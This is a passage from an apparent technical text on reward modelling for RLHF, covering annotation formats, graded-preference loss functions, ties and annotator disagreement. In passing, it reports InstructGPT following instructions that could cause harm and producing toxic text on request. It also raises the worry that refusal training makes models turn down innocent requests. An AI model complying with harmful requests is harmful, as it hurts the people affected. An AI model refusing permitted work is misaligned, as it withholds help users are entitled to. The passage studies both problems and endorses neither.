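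Dsouza and Kovatchev's data separate the effects better, because the same people used both formats. An annotator's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own ratings on 60% of pairs, barely more than the 59% match between different people's direct choices. Weighted kappa shows a clearer difference, at 0.50 for the same person and 0.40 for different people. Some of the mismatches between a person's choices and ratings may reflect a change of mind between sessions. However, the two formats produced strong disagreements on largely different pairs, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the disagreements arose only because some pairs were hard to judge, the same pairs should have caused them in both formats.

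Annotators may pay attention to different features depending on the format. Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators to explain their judgements. In one example, people choosing between two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating them separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instruction. According to the paper's abstract, however, raters favour dense responses, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

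The format can also change which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo because human labels were too expensive. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. When people compared the chosen responses with those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively.

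The second difference is too small to show that ratings-trained models do better under ratings. But the large advantage of training on comparisons disappeared when the evaluation format changed. A company that collects comparisons, trains on them and then tests its model with more comparisons could mistake a preference specific to that format for a general improvement.

### Errors that annotators share

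More agreement brings labels closer to the true objective only if the disagreement came from errors that a comparison removes. The rating formula shows why, once perceived quality is split into three parts:

r_a(y) = o_a + s_a · [T(y) + b(y) + e_a(y)]

T(y) is how good the response is by the true objective. The shared bias b(y) is an error that all the annotators make, and e_a(y) is annotator a's own error. For two responses, the choice depends on the sign of

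[T(y_1) − T(y_2)] + [b(y_1) − b(y_2)] + [e_a(y_1) − e_a(y_2)]

The offset and scale no longer matter, but the shared bias is still there.

Suppose an accurate answer to a medical question has a true value of 3, and a confident but mistaken answer has a true value of 2. Confidence impresses all the annotators, so they perceive the mistaken answer as a 4 and the accurate answer as a 3. If their individual errors are small, they will all choose the mistaken answer. Their numerical ratings might not match at all, so converting them to comparisons could raise agreement from zero to 100% even though every label would be wrong.

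In this example the annotators agreed more because their scale differences had been hiding a shared mistake. If the shared bias had added only 0.5, the accurate answer would still have won, and removing the scale differences would have made the labels more useful. So coarse labels can help when people mostly perceive what the designers care about but report it on different scales. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether they do.

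Shah and colleagues knew the correct answers for five of their tasks, so they could check for this. Direct comparisons were closer to the truth on all five, so the argument held for those tasks. But workers estimating the distance between two cities are looking for the same number the researchers have. An annotator judging a chatbot's response has to decide what counts as good, and the whole team can share a standard that differs from the designers'.

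A preference label also combines many considerations. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length among them, along with the annotator's culture and the interface. If a layout makes every annotator favour the longer response, for example, that preference becomes part of the shared bias. Training a policy to maximise the reward model's score can then make the bias much more visible.

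### InstructGPT's change of priorities

Instructions can also make every annotator apply a standard that differs from the true objective. InstructGPT's contractors prioritized helpfulness when labelling the training data, but in the final evaluations they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, which are what Ouyang and colleagues "really care about".

Under the evaluation instructions, contractors were to prefer the more truthful and harmless response in most cases. They could still prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless response if it was much more helpful and the task wasn't in a high-stakes area, such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice.

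Suppose a customer asks for an advertisement claiming that a herbal tea cures diabetes. One response is a persuasive advertisement, and the other explains that the claim is false and offers to describe the tea's taste instead. A careful contractor would probably choose the advertisement under the training instructions, but should choose the other response under the evaluation instructions, because the claim is false and could lead someone to stop treatment.

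If 90% of contractors follow the instructions in both training and evaluation, raw agreement is 82% in both. But a reward model that fits the training choices scores the advertisement 2.2 points above the refusal, while one that fits the evaluation choices scores the advertisement 2.2 points below it. This difference doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale, so converting ratings into comparisons wouldn't bring the training labels closer to what OpenAI wanted.

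InstructGPT's behaviour is consistent with labels that reward doing what the user asks. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. When told to produce toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say the models' greatest limitation is perhaps that they usually follow instructions even when this could cause real-world harm. The labels may not be the only cause, because supervised fine-tuning also taught the model to follow instructions before the reward model was involved.

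The two orders of priority probably lead to the same choice on many prompts. A summary that invents facts, for example, is usually less helpful as well as less truthful. In tasks where a response should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, even though the training instructions put helpfulness first. Contractors marked only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, which is a very rough indication of how often helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict. The training labels could therefore be a good guide on most requests, except those where OpenAI cared most about the difference between the two orders.

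OpenAI also changed how it asked about harm. Early in the project, contractors judged whether a response was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how someone would use it. OpenAI replaced the question with more specific ones, such as whether the response contained violent content. These are easier to answer from the text alone, but contractors who answer them correctly can still flag a harmless violent scene in a novel or miss dangerous advice that is calm and polite. Ouyang and colleagues call the new questions "proxy criteria" and don't report whether the change affected agreement.

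The obvious way to fix the mismatch in priorities is to train on labels that put truthfulness and harmlessness first, at least for some requests. Ouyang and colleagues say they were exploring this, mainly by having the model refuse certain instructions. They had left it for later because the right level of caution depends on the application, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. OpenAI would have to settle these issues before writing the annotators' instructions, whether the annotators gave ratings or picked winners.

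## Putting the strength of a preference back into the loss

Suppose an annotator marks one response as "significantly better" than another, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher. The plain pairwise loss for this pair is −log σ(1), or 0.313, and its gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.269. Both numbers would be the same if the annotator had marked the response as only "slightly better". Several modified losses also use the strength of the preference, and they treat this pair quite differently.

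### Margins, weights and soft labels

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three modifications that came out of large technology companies. Meta's researchers tried the first while training Llama 2, an open language model from 2023. They subtracted a margin m from the reward gap Δ:

−log σ(Δ − m)

They set the margin to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The example pair has a gap of 1 and a margin of 3, so its loss is −log σ(−2), or 2.127, and the push rises to 0.881. Both values are the same as they would be without a margin if the losing response had scored 2 points higher than the winning one. The loss keeps falling after the gap passes 3, so the margin isn't a target.

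At NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplied the loss by the strength instead:

−m · log σ(Δ)

With m = 3, the example pair's loss is 0.940 and its push is 0.807, three times the plain values. Putting three copies of the pair in the training set would have the same effect.

These two losses push the example pair about equally hard, but they differ on pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong. If the gap were −3, the push would be 0.998 with the margin and 2.858 with the weight. Wang and colleagues see an advantage in learning most from strong preferences, because they expect annotators to make fewer mistakes on them than on slight ones. They also object that the margin loss is high even for pairs the reward model already ranks correctly, like the example, and could move the model away from correct predictions. This objection is less convincing,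 because the margin loss always pushes the winning response's score up relative to the losing one's.

Apple's researchers used soft labels, which turn the strength into a probability p:

−p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ)

The probabilities might be 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the four levels. The loss is then the same as for a split vote, as if 95 out of 100 annotators had chosen the "significantly better" response. The example pair's loss is 0.363 and its push is 0.219, a smaller push than under the plain loss. The push stops when σ(Δ) reaches 0.95, at a gap of 2.94, and for a "slightly better" pair it stops at 1.10. Soft labels therefore limit the gap even when a pair has only one label, while the plain loss does not limit it.

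### Regression and learned thresholds

Regression uses ratings of single responses and doesn't need pairs at all. The reward model predicts each response's rating, and the loss is the squared error. For two responses with scores r_w and r_l and ratings q_w and q_l, it is

(r_w − q_w)² + (r_l − q_l)²

Suppose annotators rated the winning response 4 and the losing one 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the reward model predicts 3 and 2. The gap between the predictions is 1, the regression loss (the sum of squared errors) is 2, and each score is pushed towards its rating by a gradient of size 2. Predictions of 1 and 0 would have the same gap but a loss of 10. Regression therefore fixes the zero point, which the pairwise loss leaves free, and a score of 3 means the same thing for any prompt. By contrast, the best pairwise model that Wang and colleagues trained gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7 on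 RewardBench, a standard collection of test pairs. A response that scored −15 was as likely to be the worse one in its pair as the better one.

The drawback of regression is that it is affected by every difference in how annotators use the rating scale. It also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Margins, weights and soft labels have a similar problem, since someone has to choose their values by hand.

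Afsharrad and colleagues learn these distances from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It assumes that an annotator perceives the reward gap plus a random error, then reports the level whose range contains the result. Thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ separate the levels, and training adjusts them along with the reward model. If the thresholds are symmetric, so that the same distances apply whichever response wins, then

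P("significantly better") = σ(Δ − ζ₃)

P("better") = σ(ζ₃ − Δ) − σ(ζ₂ − Δ)

P("slightly better") = σ(ζ₂ − Δ) − σ(ζ₁ − Δ)

P(tie) = σ(ζ₁ − Δ) − σ(−ζ₁ − Δ)

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded level. If the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the example pair has a probability of σ(−1.5), or 0.182, a loss of 1.701 and a push of 0.818. At the top level, this is exactly the margin loss with a learned margin. At lower levels, the loss can push in either direction. A "slightly better" pair with a gap of 1 gets no push because it is in the middle of its range, from 0.5 to 1.5. If the gap were larger, training would bring the scores closer together.

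The table shows the example pair under each loss, and how hard training would push if the annotator had called the winning response "slightly better" instead. For regression, the "slightly better" pair has ratings of 3 and 2.

| Loss | Loss, "significantly better" | Push, "significantly better" | Push, "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pairwise | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Margin | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
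| Scaled | 0.940 | 0.807 | 0.269 |
| Soft labels | 0.363 | 0.219 | 0.019 |
| Regression on ratings | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 |
| Ordinal regression | 1.701 | 0.818 | 0 |

The useful comparison is along each row, because changing the learning rate would multiply every push in a row by the same amount. At this gap, the margin loss pushes the strong pair less than twice as hard as the slight pair, and the scaled loss pushes it three times as hard. With the last three losses, the slight pair has reached or nearly reached its final gap.

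In ordinal regression, if every gap already falls in the right range, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number greater than one lowers the loss further, so they can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and also saw it happen in training. They prevent it by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds, which indirectly keeps the scores small too.

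### Keeping ties

OpenAI dropped ties from InstructGPT's training data because the plain loss needs a winner. A soft label can represent a tie as p = 0.5, which makes the loss lowest when the two scores are equal. If a tied pair has a gap of 1, training pushes the scores together with a force of 0.231. Ordinal regression has a separate level for ties, which also pushes the scores together, with a force of 0.440 for the thresholds above. With either loss, OpenAI could have trained directly on the tie between summaries B and C in the earlier example.

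*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* explains that making annotators choose a winner adds noise. If two responses are equally good and the form only offers "better" and "worse", either answer is wrong, and the training set records it as a real preference. Adding a tie option lets annotators label such pairs accurately.

The paper generalises this argument on the condition that the average label across annotators equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. If that share is 80% and annotators can only answer 0 or 1, the labels have a variance of 0.16. If they can also call a tie, worth 0.5, they could meet the condition with 60% wins and 40% ties, and the variance falls to 0.06. With further levels at 0.25 and 0.75, they could give 0.75 four times out of five and 1 otherwise, for a variance of 0.01. The average is 0.8 each time, so with unlimited data all three kinds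 of label lead to the same reward model, but finer labels need fewer pairs to reach it.

A plain choice meets this condition if the annotators are a random sample of the population. A graded label meets it only if annotators report how many people would share their preference, rather than how strongly they feel it. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* suggests telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response, but annotators may not be able to estimate this. Graded labels reduce random noise, but if annotators use "significantly better" too freely, the labels have a consistent error that more data won't remove.

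The paper's experiments test only the reduction in noise. The researchers calculated the labels from an existing reward model's scores, in a way that guaranteed the condition. They then trained two smaller reward models, with about 1 and 2 billion parameters, on labels with two, three or five levels. With two, three and five levels respectively, accuracy on RewardBench was 76.7%, 80.2% and 81.0% for the 1-billion-parameter model, and 82.4%, 85.8% and 85.8% for the 2-billion-parameter model. Most of the improvement came from adding the tie. On pairs similar to the training data, the number of levels changed accuracy by less than half a point.

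In a second experiment, the researchers kept the total at 32,768 pairs and replaced some ordinary pairs with ties. With 25% to 75% ties, accuracy on similar pairs rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points, while the change on RewardBench ranged from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 1.2. A reward model trained only on ties failed, as expected, since it can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score. The test somewhat understates the benefit of keeping ties, because a company that stops dropping them gains extra pairs without giving up any others.

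An older formula for ties, published by Rao and Kupper in 1967, gives the first response a winning probability of e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + λe^(r₂)). The constant λ is at least 1, and larger values make ties more likely. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* argues against the formula because someone has to tune λ and because it is hard to extend beyond three levels. But the formula can be rewritten as σ(Δ − log λ), which is the ordinal model with a single threshold, ζ₁ = log λ. Ordinal regression answers both objections because it learns the threshold from the data and can add more thresholds for more levels.

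### NVIDIA's comparison of ratings and preferences

To compare regression with pairwise training fairly, Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and preferences for the same responses. Each annotator rated two responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Annotators couldn't choose a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid. Three to five people judged most pairs, and NVIDIA combined and filtered their judgements as it later did for HelpSteer3, which left 7,118 pairs.

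Agreement on the raw labels was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. This version of kappa penalises disagreements by the square of their distance, so −3 against 3 counts far more than −1 against 1. Kappa rose to 0.843 after NVIDIA selected the three most similar judgements and removed the widely spread ones, and to 0.878 after it also removed the pairs whose average rounded to zero. Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of good reliability.

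The kappa of 0.878 is a weak sign of agreement, because the filters keep the pairs on which people happened to agree. If three annotators had chosen among the six levels at random, the filters would have kept a quarter of the pairs. All three annotators would have been on the same side in every pair kept, and kappa would have been between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on whether −1 and 1 count as one step apart or two. NVIDIA kept about 70% of its pairs, so its annotators did much better than chance. The raw kappa and the share of pairs kept are better evidence of this than 0.878.

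The strength of a preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, and 93.4% of strong preferences went with a difference of 3 or 4 points. Annotators had just rated both responses when they compared them, which probably made their preferences more consistent with their ratings. The comparisons still added information, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

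All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The best regression model, trained on helpfulness alone, scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The pairwise models started either from the language model directly or from that regression model.

| Pairwise loss | From the language model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
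| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best in both columns, and when used alone it scored close to regression. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in them. Combining the two formats worked better than using either alone. When they replaced the direct comparisons in the second stage with pairs calculated from the ratings, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.9, so asking people to compare was worthwhile even when ratings were already available.

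These differences are small. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so each score has a sampling error of roughly half a point. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench itself to choose the best learning rate and checkpoint for each model. Cleaning the data had about as much effect as changing the loss. The best scaled model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when they put back the pairs with widely spread annotator judgements, and to 92.3 when they also averaged all the judgements instead of the three closest.

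The advantage of the scaled loss largely disappeared in the finished language models. Wang and colleagues trained policies with three versions of DPO, which applies the pairwise loss directly to the policy. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which GPT-4 judges the responses, the plain version won 52.8% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, the margin version 52.6% and the scaled version 52.9%, with error margins of nearly 3 points. They did not compare the three losses in reinforcement learning, where they used only one pairwise reward model, their best scaled one.

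### Testing the ordinal loss

Afsharrad and colleagues compared their ordinal losses with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They started from three language models, Llama, Mistral and Zephyr, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives average RewardBench scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Training data and model | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Symmetric ordinal |
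|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.722 | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 0.749 | 0.800 | 0.694 | 0.779 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.807 | 0.768 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.807 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 0.727 | 0.756 | 0.699 | 0.749 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.764 |
| Average | 0.754 | 0.768 | 0.738 | 0.785 |

The symmetric ordinal loss did best in three of the six rows and had the highest average, 1.7 points above the scaled loss. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect subtle differences in content and are unaffected by differences in style, it came first in four of six cases. It averaged 0.638 there, compared with 0.628 for the margin loss, the next best.

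Learned thresholds alone don't seem to explain this. Afsharrad and colleagues also tried a version with separate thresholds for each direction, so that "A is much better" and "B is much better" could have different ranges. It averaged 0.751 on RewardBench, below both the margin and scaled losses. They take the success of the symmetric version as evidence that people's preferences are symmetric. But a drop of more than 3 points from adding three thresholds could also mean that results vary a lot between training runs, and they trained with a single random seed.

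Their test of noisy labels gives an idea of this variation. They moved a share of the strength labels up or down one level at random and retrained the symmetric model. With 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels moved, RewardBench scores were 0.828, 0.829, 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. Moving every label can't really be better than moving three quarters of them, so a difference of 3 or 4 points between two runs may mean little, and many of the differences in the table are no larger than that.

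The same test suggests that the exact level hardly matters for choosing the better response. Moving a label by one level can turn "slightly better" into a tie or into "better", but it never reverses a preference, and a strong preference remains fairly strong. Replacing labels with random ones lowered the score much more, to 0.757 when half the labels were random. Training the reward model seems to require the direction of each preference and perhaps a rough idea of its strength.

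#### Fewer errors, and smaller ones

Only one of these experiments, which trained Llama on HelpSteer2, includes the plain pairwise loss. On RewardBench, the plain model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the symmetric ordinal model ranked 282 wrongly, 35% fewer. When the plain model was wrong, it scored the worse response 3.827 points higher on average, compared with 0.501 for the ordinal model. The plain model's largest errors were around 20 points, while the ordinal model's didn't exceed 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordinal model makes its mistakes on ambiguous pairs and with little confidence.

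Rescaling the scores changes the size of the errors but not their number. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average error to about 0.5 without changing any ranking. The two models' scores are probably on different scales. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small, and in a similar run on HelpSteer3 they mostly stayed between about −2 and 2 on held-out pairs. The plain loss has no comparable constraint when each pair has one label, and the researchers trained for eight epochs, although both OpenAI and NVIDIA found that training for more than one led to overfitting.

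In both models, the largest error was also about five times the average error, which is what a simple change of scale would produce. A fairer comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical gap on pairs it ranks correctly. Scale matters little in reinforcement learning as long as the designers adjust β, the weight of the KL penalty, to match it. The 87% reduction in average error therefore isn't evidence of safer rewards.

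#### Predicting the strength

On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric ordinal model predicted the exact strength level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to the scores of models already trained with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. The best of these results were 16.1% exact and 48.7% within one level. They conclude that the thresholds have to be learned together with the reward.

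The training and test sets seem to include the pairs whose average rounded to zero, since they contain 9,125 pairs, while NVIDIA had 7,118 left after removing zeros. About 22% of all the pairs were zeros and another 33% were slight preferences. If the test pairs had the same mix, always guessing a tie would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The ordinal model clearly beats this simple baseline, but the models with thresholds fitted afterwards do worse than it. Their thresholds came from gaps on the training pairs, which overfitting had probably inflated, so these models are a poor standard for judging the ordinal model.

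A zero in this dataset also usually means that annotators picked different sides, not that they judged the responses to be tied. An ordinal model trained on these labels treats disagreement as a sign that the responses are roughly equal, even though each annotator may have had a clear preference.

### Estimating strength without asking for it

Most comparison datasets record only a winner, but some contain other clues to the strength of each preference. *ResponseRank* uses two, the time an annotator took to answer and the share of annotators who agreed. Neither reliably measures strength on a common scale, since some people read faster than others and some prompts take longer. The method therefore uses only the order of the clues within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator.

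Suppose the same annotator chose a winner in 1.2 seconds for one pair and 2.3 seconds for another. The method ranks the first pair above the second, and both above a fixed gap of 0. It then trains the reward gaps to match this ranking with the Plackett-Luce formula, which the earlier discussion of the loss applied to responses. If the current gaps are 1 and 0.5, the probability of the ranking is

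e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.5 + 1) · e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.315

and the loss is 1.15. Training raises both gaps above zero and tends to make the first one larger. If a pair has no such clue, it forms a group of its own and the formula becomes the plain pairwise loss, so a dataset can mix both kinds of pair.

In simulations where faster answers did indicate stronger preferences, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match the plain loss. Response times did not help on MultiPref, a real dataset, perhaps because its annotators spent part of the time answering other questions. Using agreement between annotators instead raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 points. The annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant even over 30 training runs.

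With annotator agreement as the signal of preference strength, *ResponseRank* matched the plain loss using about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four annotations per pair, and the plain loss used only one of them. A company with a fixed budget would have to compare this method with buying single labels for up to four times as many pairs.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to keep trying response times. If the reward gap between two responses is 5, people choose the better one 99.3% of the time, and if it is 6, 99.8% of the time, so telling these gaps apart would take a very large number of choices. For rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, the error from learning on choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. The paper assumes that people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, and so decide faster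 when the difference is larger. Under that assumption, adding response times reduces the growth from exponential to polynomial. However, comparing two long chatbot responses takes a lot of reading, and the time spent reading may hide how quickly people decide.

### When strength labels are worth collecting

Strength labels can help most when the number of people who prefer a response is a poor guide to how much better it is. In the earlier example, 95% of annotators preferred a response without a harmless typing error, while only 60% noticed a dangerous mistake in medical advice. Suppose now that everyone who judges the typing error calls the difference slight. For the medical advice, those who notice the mistake call the correct response "significantly better", and the other 40% slightly prefer the dangerous one. The best gap under each loss is then:

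| Loss | Typing error | Medical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pairwise | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| Margin | 3.90 | 2.40 |
| Scaled | 2.94 | 1.50 |
| Soft labels | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Ordinal regression, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.92 | 2.09 |
| Regression, ratings 1 or 3 points apart | 0.90 | 1.40 |

Every modified loss narrows the difference, and the last two reverse it, so the medical mistake is penalized more than the typing error. Accuracy on a benchmark like RewardBench wouldn't show this improvement, because all six losses rank both pairs correctly. It would matter in reinforcement learning, where the distances between scores affect what the policy learns. Using preference strength also gives more influence to people who describe all their preferences as strong, which may be unfair when groups of annotators want different things.

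The benefit depends on annotators using the levels in the same way. NVIDIA's instructions define the levels by the kind of fault. "Slightly better" is for matters of taste or small differences in clarity and formatting, and annotators shouldn't use it if one response is less correct or follows the instructions less well. "Much better" applies to cases such as a correct answer against an incorrect one. With these definitions, the strength label also partly reflects why the annotator chose a response, and annotators don't have to judge how strongly they feel as much.

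The slight preferences remain the least reliable part of the data, as the repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested. In NVIDIA's data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and most of this imbalance came from slight preferences. The second response may have been better more often, since the helpfulness ratings were similarly imbalanced, but annotators may also have favoured whichever response they read last. Annotators also had instructions to choose the shorter response when everything else was equal, so some slight preferences reflect that rule.

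According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, annotators for Llama 3 chose between four strength levels, and Meta combined the top two and discarded the pairs in the bottom two. The reward model therefore trained on coarse labels again, but only for pairs where annotators had called the preference clear. This wastes the work done on the discarded pairs, though it needs only a rough distinction between strong and weak preferences.

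OpenAI could have made the same distinction for InstructGPT without collecting more labels, because its contractors had already rated every response from 1 to 7. Only one contractor labeled each comparison, so the exact difference between two ratings would have been noisy. Giving more weight to pairs rated three or more points apart would have used the most reliable part of that information and depended less on how each contractor used the middle of the scale.

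## When annotators disagree for reasons other than noise

If 60 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B, the pairwise loss is lowest when A's score is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, above B's. The Bradley-Terry model treats the split as random error among people judging the same quality. But the same split could come from 60 people who always prefer A and 40 who always prefer B.

Asking everyone a second time would help tell these cases apart. If each choice is a random draw with a 60% chance of A, one person's two answers match 52% of the time, the same rate as for two different people. If everyone has a fixed preference, one person's answers always match, while two people still agree only about 52% of the time. Real annotators fall in between. In the translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, people who compared the same pairs twice were more consistent with themselves than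 with each other. Unless they remembered their first answers, some of their disagreement came from lasting differences between them.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. The datasets' publishers had released only combined labels, but they gave the researchers each annotator's labels. The researchers counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses, unless all their preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's were contested.

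The researchers drew up a list of ten causes from 100 contested pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well on the causes (kappa was just under 0.6). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
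| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
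| Errors | Made-up facts, broken text and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

One HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database). One response described itself as a robust, scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Both are reasonable readings of the instruction. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators disagreed about which response was better.

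Zhang and colleagues estimate that individual preferences about matters like length, complexity and the meaning of the prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and conclude that most disagreement isn't annotator error. The conclusion is plausible, but their method favours it. They inferred the causes from the responses, without asking the annotators. If someone clicks carelessly on a pair with one long and one short response, any resulting disagreement looks like a difference of taste about length. They also left out pairs on which everyone's preference was slight, which removed many of the cases where random error is most likely.

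Annotators can also disagree because some notice a mistake in a response and others don't. More time or better instructions might settle those disagreements, but not a disagreement about whether a 356-word response on necklaces is too long.

### How reward models score contested pairs

If 60% of people prefer one response to another, a reward model should score it only slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, either on the majority's choice for each pair or on every annotator's label separately. The table gives the average win probability these models assigned to the response they scored higher, on pairs not used in training.

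| New pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Contested | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly contested | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

For each pair in the bottom row, some annotators thought one response was significantly better and others thought the other was. On MultiPref, the reward models were at least as confident about these pairs as about pairs annotators agreed on. Training on every label made the models less confident about every kind of pair, but they were still more confident about the contested pairs than about the ties. Each row contains between 69 and 298 pairs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

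The figures for ties may be low because tied responses are often similar, so a reward model gives them similar scores. The responses in a contested pair differ in some obvious way, such as length, and the reward model may have learned which kind of response annotators usually prefer.

Developers often evaluate chatbots by having another language model judge the responses, and this has the same weakness. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's contested pairs and 73.1% of the pairs annotators agreed on. They also looked for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark made from real users' requests. On 21 of the 50 prompts they identified as most divisive, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge favoured the complying response every time. If a developer wanted a model to refuse whenever a reasonable user might object, the benchmark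 would score the model lower for those refusals.

### Sixty slight preferences against forty strong ones

Counting votes also ignores how strongly people prefer their choice. Suppose the 60 people who chose A prefer it slightly and the 40 who chose B prefer it strongly. With coarse labels, A's reward is still 0.405 higher than B's. But if a slight preference has a strength of 1, a strong one has a strength of 3, and strengths can be added across people, A gets 60 points and B gets 120, a lead for B of 0.6 points per person.

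Some of the losses for graded labels would also rank B higher. With weights of 1 and 3, the scaled loss puts B ahead by log(120/60), or 0.69. Regression on ratings that differ by 1 and 3 points puts B ahead by 0.6.

Reinforcement learning can turn the narrow majority for A into a policy that almost always produces A. If A and B are equally likely at the start, the ideal policy with InstructGPT's β of 0.02 produces A more than 600 million times as often as B. With a β of 1, it would match the vote, producing A 60% of the time and B 40%.

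The case for B depends on comparing how strongly different people feel. If the majority's slight preferences are worth 2.5 points each on the minority's scale, A wins by 150 to 120. We can't tell from their choices whether this is so. Standardising each person's ratings gives everyone the same spread, which amounts to assuming that everyone cares equally on average. People also have a reason to exaggerate if they know that strong preferences count for more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, whose work is discussed below, add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

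Coarse labels still involve comparing the strength of different people's preferences, because one vote per person treats all preferences as equally strong. That assumption looks clearly wrong in some cases. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college and is trained on its users' feedback. Most users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns not to mention it, so poorer students miss information they need to afford college, while the majority only have a little less to read.

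The designers also need to know why people disagree. If the 40 people preferred B because they noticed dangerous advice in A, B is the better response by the designers' standard, regardless of the total strength of preference on each side. If the 40 preferred B because they like shorter answers, the designers have to decide how to weigh one group's taste against another's.

### Reward modelling as an election

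Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they were following. The researchers show that when hidden context makes people disagree, the pairwise loss combines their preferences using a voting rule called the Borda count.

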